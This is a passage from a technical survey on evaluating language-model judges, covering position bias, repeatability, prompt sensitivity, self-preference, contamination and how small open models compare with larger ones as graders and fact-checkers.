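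The grading scale can affect how often a judge agrees with humans. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), the open model Qwen 2.5 72B graded students' short answers to science questions. It matched 76% of the human labels when the only options were "correct" and "incorrect", but 57% when there were five labels, and kappa fell from 0.51 to 0.34. A judge's verdicts can also change when it compares answers instead of marking them individually. In *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B did both, and its marks conflicted with its choices in 23% of pairs, although this includes pairs in which it gave equal marks and then preferred one answer.

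It also helps to write down the expected results before running the test, because a list written afterwards could include only the predictions that worked. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, recorded 83 predictions about judges before running their experiments. They tested 81, and 32 met the standard they had set.

### Scoring the replies

The tester then runs the frozen judge on the unseen items. Some replies will contain no readable verdict. The simplest rule, which Shah and colleagues used, counts an unreadable reply as a miss on a flawed output and as a false alarm on a sound one. Suppose a judge receives 100 flawed outputs, catches 72, passes 18 and returns 10 unreadable replies. Its detection rate is 72% under this rule, but 80% if the tester drops the unreadable replies. If the real system will retry after an unreadable reply, the test should too.

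A program that silently assigns a default verdict to unreadable replies can do more damage. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. Accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points, but their program had replaced every unreadable first-round verdict with "A" and had not saved the original replies, so they could not tell how much of the gain came from the debate. A tester should save every raw reply and report how many the program could read. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, also record refusals separately from garbled replies, because the two need different fixes.

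A judge can reject a flawed output for the wrong reason. Shah and colleagues tested whether judges detect that an answer cites an internet standard that a newer one has replaced. They counted a catch only if the judge named the cited document and said it had been replaced. They also asked the same question with a date before the replacement, which made the same answer correct. In a pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation regardless of the date, so it would have looked excellent if tested only on the flawed answers.

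### Swapping the order

In a pairwise test, the judge should see every pair twice, with the answers swapped the second time. Two figures then describe the effect of order:

flip rate = pairs in which the preferred answer changes / all pairs

position bias = distance between 0.5 and the share of verdicts that favour the first answer

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders and prefers the same answer both times in 70 of them. In 27 of the other pairs it picks whichever answer comes first, and in 3 whichever comes second. The flip rate is 30%. Each of the 70 consistent pairs gives one verdict to each position, so the first position wins 70 + 2 × 27 = 124 of 200 verdicts, or 62%, and position bias is 0.12. If the 30 flips had split 15 to 15, position bias would be zero but the judge would be just as unreliable on those pairs, so a report needs both the flip rate and the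 position bias.

The tester also has to decide how to score a flip. Suppose the judge chose the better answer in 60 of its 70 steady pairs. The table compares this judge with one that always picks the first answer.

| | This judge | Always picks the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 30% | 100% |
| Position bias | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy, averaged over both orders | 75% | 50% |
| Pairs judged correctly in both orders | 60% | 0% |

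Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, count a judge as robust to position only when it is right in both orders, because a judge that is consistently wrong is also useless. Wang and colleagues follow the common practice of recording a tie when the verdict changes with the order, which suits rankings. The worst option is to show each pair once with the better answer always in the same position. The first version of *JudgeSense* did this, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfect, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version.

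An easy extra check is to show the judge two identical answers. Any consistent preference between them must come from position. According to *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026), MT-Bench already included this check.

Position effects are smaller in better judges but have not disappeared. On LLMBar, Yang and colleagues found a flip rate of 32% for the small open Qwen3 1.7B and 12% to 15% for four much larger MiniMax models. Harder items usually cause more flips. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges and found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 8% to 25%, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often on JudgeBench. A flip rate measured on easy items may therefore understate the rate on harder ones.

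### Repeating the run

Repeatability is the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict when the tester repeats the exact prompt. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs at temperature zero. The tester has to turn off caching, or the service may return a stored reply.

Even at temperature zero, small differences in hardware rounding can change a verdict. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) ran fixed prompts five times at a temperature just above zero, and about 90% of the judgments were identical. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings, was 0.89, but it fell to 0.39 at a temperature of 0.7.

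Repeatability cannot replace the swap test, because a judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly repeatable. Real judges can come close to this. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 for repeatability but had a position bias of 0.125, and Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable judge, had the largest position bias.

### How much flips matter for a ranking

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers have made too much of flips. Their argument uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each text a strength and sets the chance that one text beats another by the gap between their strengths:

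chance that the stronger text wins = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

An ordinary flip rate gives every reversed verdict the same weight, regardless of the gap in strength between the two texts. When the gap is 0.2, the stronger text wins only 55% of the time, so a reversed verdict is unsurprising and has little effect on the ranking. When the gap is 3, the stronger text wins 95% of the time, so a reversed verdict is strong evidence of an error.

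Brocai and Becker tested four small open models and two small proprietary ones as judges. Each judge compared 200 school texts in pairs by how easy they were to understand, seeing each pair in both orders. Brocai and Becker then compared each judge's ranking with one by teachers.

| Judge | Same choice in both orders, all pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Widest quarter of pairs | Rank correlation with teachers |
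|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 79% | 70% | 92% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 84% | 73% | 97% | 0.79 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders in only 22% of pairs, and in the rest it always favoured the text shown first. It still ranked the texts about as well as GPT-5.4 nano, because its inconsistent choices counted as ties and its consistent choices between very different texts were enough to rank them. Gemma 3 12B did as well as the better of the two proprietary models. On a second task, ranking 200 student essays, it scored 0.74, while both GPT models scored about 0.68.

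Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, ranking accuracy correlated at 0.90 with consistency on the widest quarter of pairs and at 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. The weaker correlation could be chance, but Brocai and Becker acknowledge that 12 results are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When GPT-5.4 mini flipped, it favoured the first text 97% of the time on the school texts but only 3% on the essays, and both Ministral models reversed in the same way. A position bias measured on one task may therefore not hold on another.

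This defence of flips works only for rankings. If a judge has to choose between a sound answer and a version with a wrong dose, no later comparison will correct a flip, so a judge that flips will pick the flawed version half the time.

### Results by type of flaw

The last step is to report the detection rate for each type of flaw, next to the false-alarm rate. FBI did something close to this in 2024 with five judges: GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Prometheus 2, an open model trained for grading. On average, the judges missed more than half the flaws, but the results varied widely by format and type of flaw.

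Doddapaneni and colleagues defined a miss differently for each format. When scoring answers singly, a judge missed a flaw if it scored the flawed answer no lower than the original. When comparing the two answers, it missed the flaw if it did not choose the original. When grading against a reference answer, it missed the flaw if it gave the flawed answer full marks. The table shows the share of flaws missed by the two judges that did best without a reference, using the prompt that worked best in each format.

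| Judge and format | Writing | Facts | Instructions | Reasoning | Control edits handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, single score | 57% | 54% | 57% | 25% | 71% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, pair | 64% | 42% | 61% | 32% | 72% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reference | 26% | 11% | 49% | 4% | 63% |
| Gemini, single score | 61% | 73% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| Gemini, pair | 72% | 58% | 70% | 39% | 65% |
| Gemini, reference | 25% | 7% | 17% | 3% | 33% |

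Reference-guided grading did best, but part of its lead comes from how catching a flaw is defined. A judge that gives both versions 9 out of 10 misses the flaw under the first definition and catches it under the third. The control edits help show whether a judge is detecting flaws or just marking strictly. With a reference, GPT-4 Turbo gave full marks to 63% of the control edits and only 4% of the answers with faulty reasoning, so it could clearly tell the two apart. For failures to follow instructions, the difference was much smaller, at 63% and 49%.

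A reference also helps less when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that a reference helped on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries, where a judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.55 with a correct reference summary and 0.57 without one.

More detailed prompts did not always help in FBI. When giving single scores, GPT-4 Turbo missed 73% of the factual flaws with a grading rubric, compared with 54% without one. The rubric prompts used a scale of 1 to 3, which leaves little room for a small deduction. Widening the scale to 1 to 5 helped slightly.

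Judges sometimes name an error in their explanation without lowering the score. Doddapaneni and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo search the explanations for planted errors treated this way, but counting them as catches improved the results only a little. The problem persists in newer judges. In two of the worked examples in *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how judges grade students' mathematics, the judge named the student's main error but still gave too many marks. A tester can measure this by asking for a list of errors as well as a mark, and scoring the two separately.

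### What later tests found

Newer judges do very well when the flaw is obvious and the text is short. Li, Liu and colleagues planted one error in each of 2,092 answers of a few sentences, then asked seven judges to choose between the sound and flawed versions. Most scored above 90% on most measures. On 139 harder pairs, created without regard to which pairs the judges had missed, accuracy ranged from 51% for GPT-4o mini to 76% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

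The judges' relative accuracy changed with the type of flaw. When the flawed answer left out an important qualification, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 52% for GPT-4o mini, the weakest judge overall. With only 30 such pairs, neither result was clearly different from the 50% expected from guessing. Still, a reader could not detect this problem from Sonnet's overall score.

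Long material is much harder to judge. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tests judges on the work of research agents, which search for information over many steps and write a report with citations. It plants one flaw in an agent's working record or final report, and a judge succeeds if it gives the original a strictly higher score. The best of 14 judges succeeded on 46% of the flaws in reasoning, 55% of those in tool use and 48% of those in reports. Qwen3 8B, the smallest, succeeded on between 1% and 15%. Ties count as failures, so these figures are not comparable with those from a forced choice between two answers.

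Again, the overall figures combine very different results. For tool use, GPT-5.4 caught 10 of 11 structural errors but only 20 of 54 grounding errors, which concern support from evidence. Grading individual steps instead of the whole record raised GPT-5.4's score on reasoning flaws from 37% to 56%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24% to 55%. In real use, nobody knows which step contains the flaw, so the judge would have to grade every step and could raise a false alarm on each one.

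Counting false alarms changed the ranking of the judges in *C2-Faith* (2026), a test with planted reasoning errors. DeepSeek-V3.1 detected the most errors but also flagged 29.6% of the unaltered chains of reasoning, which made OpenAI's o4-mini the better judge.

### Prompt sensitivity

A good judge should return the same verdicts when two prompts ask for the same judgment in different words. Subasic and colleagues took grading prompts from earlier studies, had a model write four paraphrases of each, and ran all the versions with five models. Fleiss' kappa was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same. Across the reworded prompts, it averaged 0.40 in their table of results, though the paper's text gives 0.24. Ten people who followed the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

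Some of the drop may come from the measure, which treats 7 and 8 out of ten as complete disagreement. That can't explain all of it, because yes-or-no questions about conversations averaged only 0.26 to 0.39. Some paraphrases may also have changed the standard. For example, one replaced "understandable" with "clear and easy to comprehend", which is arguably more demanding. Judgments on whether an answer stuck to its evidence were the most consistent, at 0.69.

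To separate the effect of wording from ordinary noise, Bellibatlu and colleagues had each of 25 judges assess every item twice under each of two wordings. They then subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the drop was large enough to matter in practice on only two. Agreement fell most when judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, by roughly three times as much as on the next most affected task. A judge that often disagrees with itself has little agreement left to lose, so this method can make it look insensitive to wording. The researchers therefore did not interpret results where agreement between repeats was below 0.90.

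Other results on changing the prompt or output format vary widely. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching between two equivalent prompts changed the preferred answer in 5 of 20 cases. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, gave the same verdict in 275 of 299 cases after both the prompt and the output format changed. The size of the effect evidently depends on the task and the judge, so it is worth measuring each time.

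Verdicts that change more between wordings of the prompt than between repeats of the same wording are a sign of prompt sensitivity. A tester can write three to five versions of the prompt, run each on the development items, and report the range of results along with the result for the chosen version. If the range is wide, clearer criteria or fewer points on the scale may narrow it. Combining the verdicts from several wordings also helps. Running five versions costs five times as much as running one, but Subasic and colleagues got 86% of the benefit for about twice the cost of one prompt by combining them selectively.

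### Test items in the training data

FBI, MT-Bench and JudgeBench are public, so their items, possibly with the labels, may be in a model's training data. A judge that has memorized these items will score higher on them than on new items of the same kind and difficulty. A higher score on the public items doesn't by itself prove memorization, since the new items may be harder.

Searching the web for the test items shows whether a leak was possible. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding faults in multiple-choice tests, has a language model do this, and GPT-5 with Google search was the most reliable combination tested. It is safer to plant flaws in recent outputs and keep the items private. Shah and colleagues' method makes new items easy to produce, since it needs only a short text for each document and a list of which documents have replaced which. A judge may still remember a well-known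 replacement, and their pilot included a version with the document numbers hidden. Sending private items to a hosted judge also shows them to the company that runs it, which is another reason to test an open-weight model on one's own machines.

### Judges that favour their own family

A judge may be more lenient towards text by its own model or a related one. A higher pass rate for its own model's flawed answers isn't enough to show this, because their flaws may be harder to spot. Suppose judge X passes 40% of the flawed answers by model X and 30% of those by model Y. If judge Y passes 35% and 25%, the flaws in model X's answers are probably harder to spot. If judge Y passes 30% of both, judge X's 10-point gap is still unexplained and may be favouritism.

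This comparison needs a grid in which every model both writes and judges. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) uses one with GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The models answer questions from passages that contain a planted false value, and the judges check the answers against the original passages. GPT-5.4 also labels whether each answer repeated the false value. Studies that copy this design should get those labels from people or an unrelated model, because a judge may be more likely to agree with its own labels.

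Li, Liu and colleagues checked whether GPT-4o, which wrote the flawed answers in their main test, had an advantage as a judge. It ranked sixth of seven, so it did not seem to find its own planted errors unusually easy to spot. But GPT-4o also wrote the sound answers, so a preference for its own style could not have favoured either side. The same is true of GPT-4 Turbo in FBI. Pairs written by one model keep self-preference from affecting a test of error detection, but they cannot show whether a judge has it.

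The simplest remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family than the systems it will grade. If that isn't possible, people should label a sample of outputs from each system, and the tester should calculate the judge's detection and false-alarm rates separately for outputs from its own family and for those from other families.

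## Small open models when the judge is given a correct answer or source text

Small judges do best when they are given the correct answer. In the JudgeBench question about a noisy channel, for example, a judge with a reference answer only has to detect that 0.79 bits differs from 0.5 bits, without working out the capacity itself.

Some comparisons are harder. The judge may have to recognise that 1/2 and 0.5 are the same number, or decide whether to accept "Elizabeth" when the correct answer is "Elizabeth I". Checking a statement against a source text is harder still, because the judge has to find the relevant passage and may need to combine several passages.

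*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) tests how much a reference answer helps judges on two sets of difficult exam questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Models answered without seeing the multiple-choice options, and people graded the answers. When given a reference answer, recent judges, including small ones, agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with one another. Judges without a reference answer agreed poorly with the human graders.

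### Small judges in 2024

*Judging the Judges*, an early comparison of small and large judges, used an easy version of the task. Nine models answered 400 trivia questions, and each judge received a list of acceptable answers. The three human graders hardly disagreed, matching their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time (Scott's pi of 0.96).

The leniency model from the same study, in which a judge either applies the criteria or guesses, can be used to roughly estimate each judge's errors. The share of wrong answers that a judge passes is the share of cases in which it guesses, multiplied by the share of those guesses in which its verdict is "correct". The table applies this formula to the study's estimates.

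| Judge | Scott's pi with people | Wrong answers passed | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 7B | 0.65 | 6% | 26% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 26% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 19% | 4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.74 | 23% | 3% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 34% | under 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.88 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 9% | 4% |

*Judging the Judges* concludes that models tend to pass answers when in doubt, and that small models do this more. The estimates suggest that small models may instead be in doubt more often. When they guess, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B both choose "correct" 82% of the time, but the 8B model guesses in 23% of cases and the 70B model in 12%. Size is not the only factor, since the older Llama 2 70B passed more wrong answers than any small judge in the table. JudgeLM 7B, a model trained for grading, made the opposite error and rejected about a quarter of the right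 answers.

Even the best judges often missed incomplete answers. One question asks for the five Tudor monarchs, and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counts as wrong because it doesn't fully identify the last three. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of underspecified answers like this one. For Llama 3 70B, the figures were 97% and 23%. A tester who cares about such cases could put the rule in the prompt, but longer instructions may make weaker judges less reliable. When the prompt included detailed guidelines, the top judges improved slightly and the others agreed less with people.

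Some of the judges also failed simple checks. Several accepted "Yes" or "Sure" as correct answers to trivia questions, and many sometimes rejected an answer copied word for word from the reference list. Both checks are easy to run on a new judge.

Leniency was no longer a problem for the large judges in *Beyond Reasoning* (2026). People and six judges graded 200 short answers, half of them to questions from the same trivia dataset. Every error the judges made was a right answer marked wrong. The open Qwen2.5 72B agreed with people on 95% of the answers by models that had gone through reinforcement learning, matching the best of the other five judges, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash. But Qwen2.5 72B is far above the 14-billion-parameter limit, and the sample was small.

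### SLMJury: sixteen small judges

Laddha and colleagues ran the largest test of small judges on this task. Two student models, one strong (Qwen2.5 32B) and one weaker (Llama 3.1 8B), each answered 32,412 questions from eight public test sets in mathematics, science and general reasoning. Sixteen open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters then marked all 64,824 answers as correct or incorrect, with the right answer in the prompt.

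Most judges did this twice, once answering in a single word and once using up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. The better setting depends on the subject. A program produced the labels by extracting each student's final answer and comparing it with the correct one.

Microsoft's Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, matched 89.55% of the labels with one-word verdicts, just ahead of Qwen3 14B at 89.51%. Much smaller models came close, with Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) at 88.22% and Qwen3 4B at 87.81% when it could reason. The smallest models were much less accurate, with Qwen3 0.6B at 76% and Llama 3.2 1B at 66%, each at its better setting.

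A judge that passed every answer would have matched about 68% of the labels, because many of the students' answers were right. Laddha and colleagues do not report this baseline, but it can be calculated from the students' scores. Weighted by the number of questions in each test set, the strong student got 78% right and the weaker one 58%.

| Test set | Passing everything | Phi-4 14B, one word | Qwen3 4B, with reasoning | Qwen2.5 7B, one word |
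|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 89% | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| GSM-Plus (altered school maths) | 70% | 97% | 92% | 97% |
| MATH (competition maths) | 63% | 92% | 93% | 93% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 85% | 88% | 88% | 61% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 81% | 88% | 88% | 60% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a scene) | 61% | 80% | 79% | 55% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 73% | 94% | 95% | 64% |
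| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 60% | 86% | 85% | 56% |
| **All answers** | **68%** | **90%** | **88%** | **77%** |

The last column shows how much performance can vary between test sets with the same judge. Qwen2.5 7B was as good as Phi-4 at grading mathematics, but on all five other test sets it did worse than a judge that passes everything. When it was allowed to reason, its overall score rose to 87%. Laddha and colleagues suspect that its training concentrated on mathematics. Validating this judge only on maths answers would not have revealed its poor grading in science.

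For the three best judges with one-word verdicts, about 60% to 65% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge passed, and the rest were right answers that it rejected. If that share holds for Phi-4, it caught about 80% of the wrong answers and rejected 5% or 6% of the right ones. Those figures are respectable, but they mean Phi-4 would have passed about one wrong answer in five, which is hard to see from its overall score of 89.55%.

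Label errors may have made the judges look worse than they are. On HellaSwag, six judges from the Phi-4 and Qwen3 families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, had best scores between 79.4% and 79.7%. On ARC-Easy, the same six reached between 87.8% and 88.0%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the benchmark's need for common sense, but WinoGrande also requires it, and the same judges scored about 94% or 95% there. A judge that is given the correct option also shouldn't need much common sense.

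It seems more likely that the program mislabelled some answers, for example by misreading which option the student had chosen. Nobody appears to have checked this by hand. People could settle it by reading a few hundred of the answers on which all the strong judges disagree with the program. HellaSwag accounts for about 60% of Phi-4's errors, and without it Phi-4 would have matched 94% of the labels.

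Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2025) had less success with an open judge on mathematics. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use*, they graded most of their experiments with the open Gemma 2 27B to save money, but for GSM8K they switched to Google's proprietary Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was noticeably better at evaluating numbers. Gemma 2 is an older model, and SLMJury's small judges from newer families did not have this problem on the same dataset.

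Instructions about how strictly to grade affected some small judges far more than others. When the prompt described a supportive teacher who gives partial credit, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86.8% to 76.6% because it began to accept wrong answers with plausible working, while Qwen3 14B barely changed, from 89.5% to 89.4%. A prompt describing a highly critical academic reviewer cut Phi-4-mini from 87.6% to 75.7% when it was allowed to reason, because it rejected right answers. Phrases like "be fair" or "be rigorous" are common in grading prompts, so it is worth testing a small judge with and without them.

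Laddha and colleagues conclude that reliable automated evaluation does not require large proprietary models. However, they tested no proprietary judge, citing cost and reproducibility, so they could not measure how the small judges compare with proprietary ones. Voting and debate among the small judges added little or made things worse, which suggests that a single judge is a sensible choice for this task.

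The study also had the judges score 80 conversations from MT-Bench without reference answers, and compared their scores with those of much larger models, not people. Phi-4-Reasoning, a version of Phi-4 that always reasons before answering, did best, with a Spearman correlation of 0.57, while Phi-4 itself came ninth with 0.21. Mukherjee and colleagues found that judges can share a standard that differs from people's, so a correlation of 0.57 may not mean much agreement with people.

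### Agreement with people, by size

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) includes human labels and proprietary judges, both of which SLMJury's test of right and wrong answers lacks. The researchers collected 1,994 answers to questions from six datasets, including technical support questions and corporate documents. Three trained annotators compared each answer with a reference and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Then 54 judges did the same. Each judge scored every answer twice, with the order of the answer and the reference swapped, and the researchers averaged the two scores.

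The main measure is each judge's average Cohen's kappa with the three people, who had an average kappa of 0.80 with one another. The published results are grouped below by judge size.

| Judges | Number | Median kappa | Lowest and highest | In the top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open, up to 4 billion parameters | 7 | 0.63 | 0.005 and 0.75 | 0 |
| Open, 7 to 14 billion | 10 | 0.71 | 0.53 and 0.77 | 1 |
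| Open, larger | 26 | 0.77 | 0.50 and 0.81 | 21 |
| Proprietary | 11 | 0.73 | 0.70 and 0.81 | 5 |

Han and colleagues argue that training matters more than size, noting that their top judges vary widely in size. That is fair for the larger models, where Gemma 3 27B scored 0.81 and Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.79. Below 14 billion parameters, size clearly made a difference, though with exceptions. The best small judge was Mistral NeMo 12B at 0.77. The July 2025 version of Qwen3 4B came second at 0.75, ahead of Qwen3 14B at 0.71.

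The small judges compare better with proprietary models than with large open ones. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o both had a kappa of 0.73, and Phi-4-mini and GPT-5's chat version both had 0.72. Among the proprietary models, only GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed with people more closely than Mistral NeMo 12B did. The study doesn't explain why several strong proprietary models did so poorly. They may have applied the half mark differently from the annotators, which would lower their kappa even if they had read the answers correctly. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

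Kappa is a more useful guide than the top tier. To enter the top tier, a judge needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the people's average score and a kappa no more than one standard deviation below theirs. That standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people, and the cut-off separates judges with almost the same kappa. Qwen2.5 32B made the top tier with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral 8x7B missed it with 0.754.

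Qwen2.5 7B did badly here too, with a kappa of 0.53, the lowest in its size group. Its poor results in two studies with different questions and different kinds of label are a reason to avoid it as a judge, at least for verdicts without much reasoning. Qwen3 14B came second of sixteen in SLMJury but was only average among the 7-to-14-billion-parameter models here, so a ranking of small judges on exam questions with one right answer may not hold for longer answers that can be partly right.

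### Checking claims against a source

A company that summarises documents usually has no reference summary, but a judge can check whether the source documents support each sentence of a summary. LLM-AggreFact, the main benchmark for this task, combines 11 datasets in which people labelled claims as supported or unsupported. A judge's score is its balanced accuracy averaged over the 11 datasets, so a judge that passes every claim scores 50%.

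Small models first showed strong results in this setting. In 2024 the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard was led by Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, which Bespoke Labs trained on artificial examples produced with Llama 3.1 405B. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* credits the result to careful selection of training data. It also recommends small checkers because they cost less. Each sentence in a long answer needs its own check, so checking an answer with GPT-4 could cost ten times as much as writing it. Running the whole benchmark cost up to $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model on one's own hardware.

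Among models without special training, scores varied widely with size. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.9 on claims from Wikipedia, compared with 78.3 for Llama 3.1 405B and 83.1 for GPT-4o. The gap was smaller on reasoning steps, where the three models scored 86.0, 92.2 and 96.6 respectively. A small general-purpose model is therefore a poor substitute for a small specialist on this task.

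The leaderboard has changed only slightly since 2024. The next table combines scores from *HalluGuard* (2025) with the standings on 15 November 2026 reported in *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

| Checker | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.5% | *HalluGuard* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | undisclosed | 77.2% | *HalluGuard* |
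| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% | *HalluGuard* |
| Qwen3 32B | 32 billion | 77.6% | *HalluGuard* |
| Nimble v4 | 9 billion | 77.8% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| Jev 1.13 | undisclosed | 78.7% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| Decider 1.2 | 27 billion | 78.7% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% | Hobbs and Hinson |
| Nimble v4 max | 27 billion | 79.5% | Hobbs and Hinson |

The five newest checkers in the table are "decision models", which return a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text. The best scores about two points higher than MiniCheck-7B and has nearly four times as many parameters. Nimble v4, the only new one with fewer than 14 billion parameters, trails the larger model in its family by 1.7 points, and two of the 11 datasets account for more than half of that gap. Hobbs and Hinson do not say which of these models have downloadable weights, so anyone who has to keep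 data in-house would need to check.

Hobbs and Hinson sell GauntletScore, a system that combines three commercial models and scores 79.51%, about the same as Nimble v4 max. Two of the models are fast, cheap decision models, and the third is a general-purpose frontier model that they do not name. When tested separately on a sample of 2,992 claims, the three had similar balanced accuracy but made different errors.

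| Model | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |
| Frontier model | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |

Suppose a team checks 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are unsupported. At these rates, decision model A would catch 68 of them and raise about 95 false alarms, while the frontier model would catch about 80 and raise about 183. Part of this difference depends on the cut-off for counting a claim as supported. Hobbs and Hinson required the model to give the claim a probability of at least 0.5. A team that wants to catch more errors can raise that cut-off, but it would need some labelled claims of its own to choose the new value.

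The averages also hide poor results on some datasets. AggreFact-CNN contains multi-sentence summaries of news articles, most of them accurate except for an occasional wrong detail. On the full test set, decision model A caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries in AggreFact-CNN. The full GauntletScore system caught 33, partly because it checked summaries one sentence at a time, which anyone using a small checker could also do. On ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, the six leading checkers all scored between 59% and 61%, not far above guessing.

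Small differences on the leaderboard mean little, because the 95% interval for GauntletScore's average is about two points wide and the top five published checkers are within one point of one another. The test labels are also public, so any of these models may have seen them in training.

A specialist model's score on a benchmark such as LLM-AggreFact may not carry over to a new subject. In *FISCAL* (2025), MiniCheck-7B classified only 58.6% of the financial claims in Fin-Fact correctly, with a recall of 39%. Training it further on artificial financial examples raised accuracy to only 62.6% and recall to only 47%.

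Even a perfect checker of this kind tests only faithfulness, one of the six criteria in GroUSE. If an otherwise accurate summary leaves out a drug's main side effect, the checker will find nothing wrong, because the source supports every sentence in the summary.

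## Small open models when the judge must find the flaw itself

Most judges in everyday use get no reference answer, because a team that already had the right answers would rarely need a judge. The judge then has to know what a sound answer looks like or work it out.

*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) shows how much worse a small model can judge without a reference answer. Its judges graded answers to numerical questions about perovskite solar cells, only 20.4% of which were right. The open Qwen3 14B reached a kappa of 0.67 with the reference answer in the prompt, but only 0.09 without it. Without the reference, it accepted 46% of the wrong answers and about 59% of the right ones (calculated from the other figures), so its approval was little evidence that an answer was right. Its verdicts would have put the accuracy of the answers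 at 48%, more than twice the true figure. Qwen3 8B was more lenient and would have put it at 62%. Claude Opus kept a kappa of 0.56 without the reference, although it rejected 31% of the right answers. These questions are an extreme case, since they depend on statistics about a collection of research results, which a judge can't verify without the data.

### Judging preferences and judging correctness

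Norman and colleagues compared 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026, collecting about 541,000 judgments in 118 runs. They used three public test sets. From MT-Bench they took 2,391 comparisons in which experts had said which of two answers they preferred, or called a tie. They also used 2,981 pairs of a better and a worse answer from RewardBench, and the 350 pairs of a right and a wrong answer from JudgeBench. The table shows kappa for nine of the judges.

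| Judge | Weights | MT-Bench | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | proprietary | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 0.51 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| GPT-oss 120B | open | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | proprietary | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.31 |
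| Qwen 3 8B | open | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.28 |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads Qwen 3 8B by 0.08 on MT-Bench and by 0.59 on JudgeBench. In raw agreement, it leads by 4 points on MT-Bench and 31 on JudgeBench.

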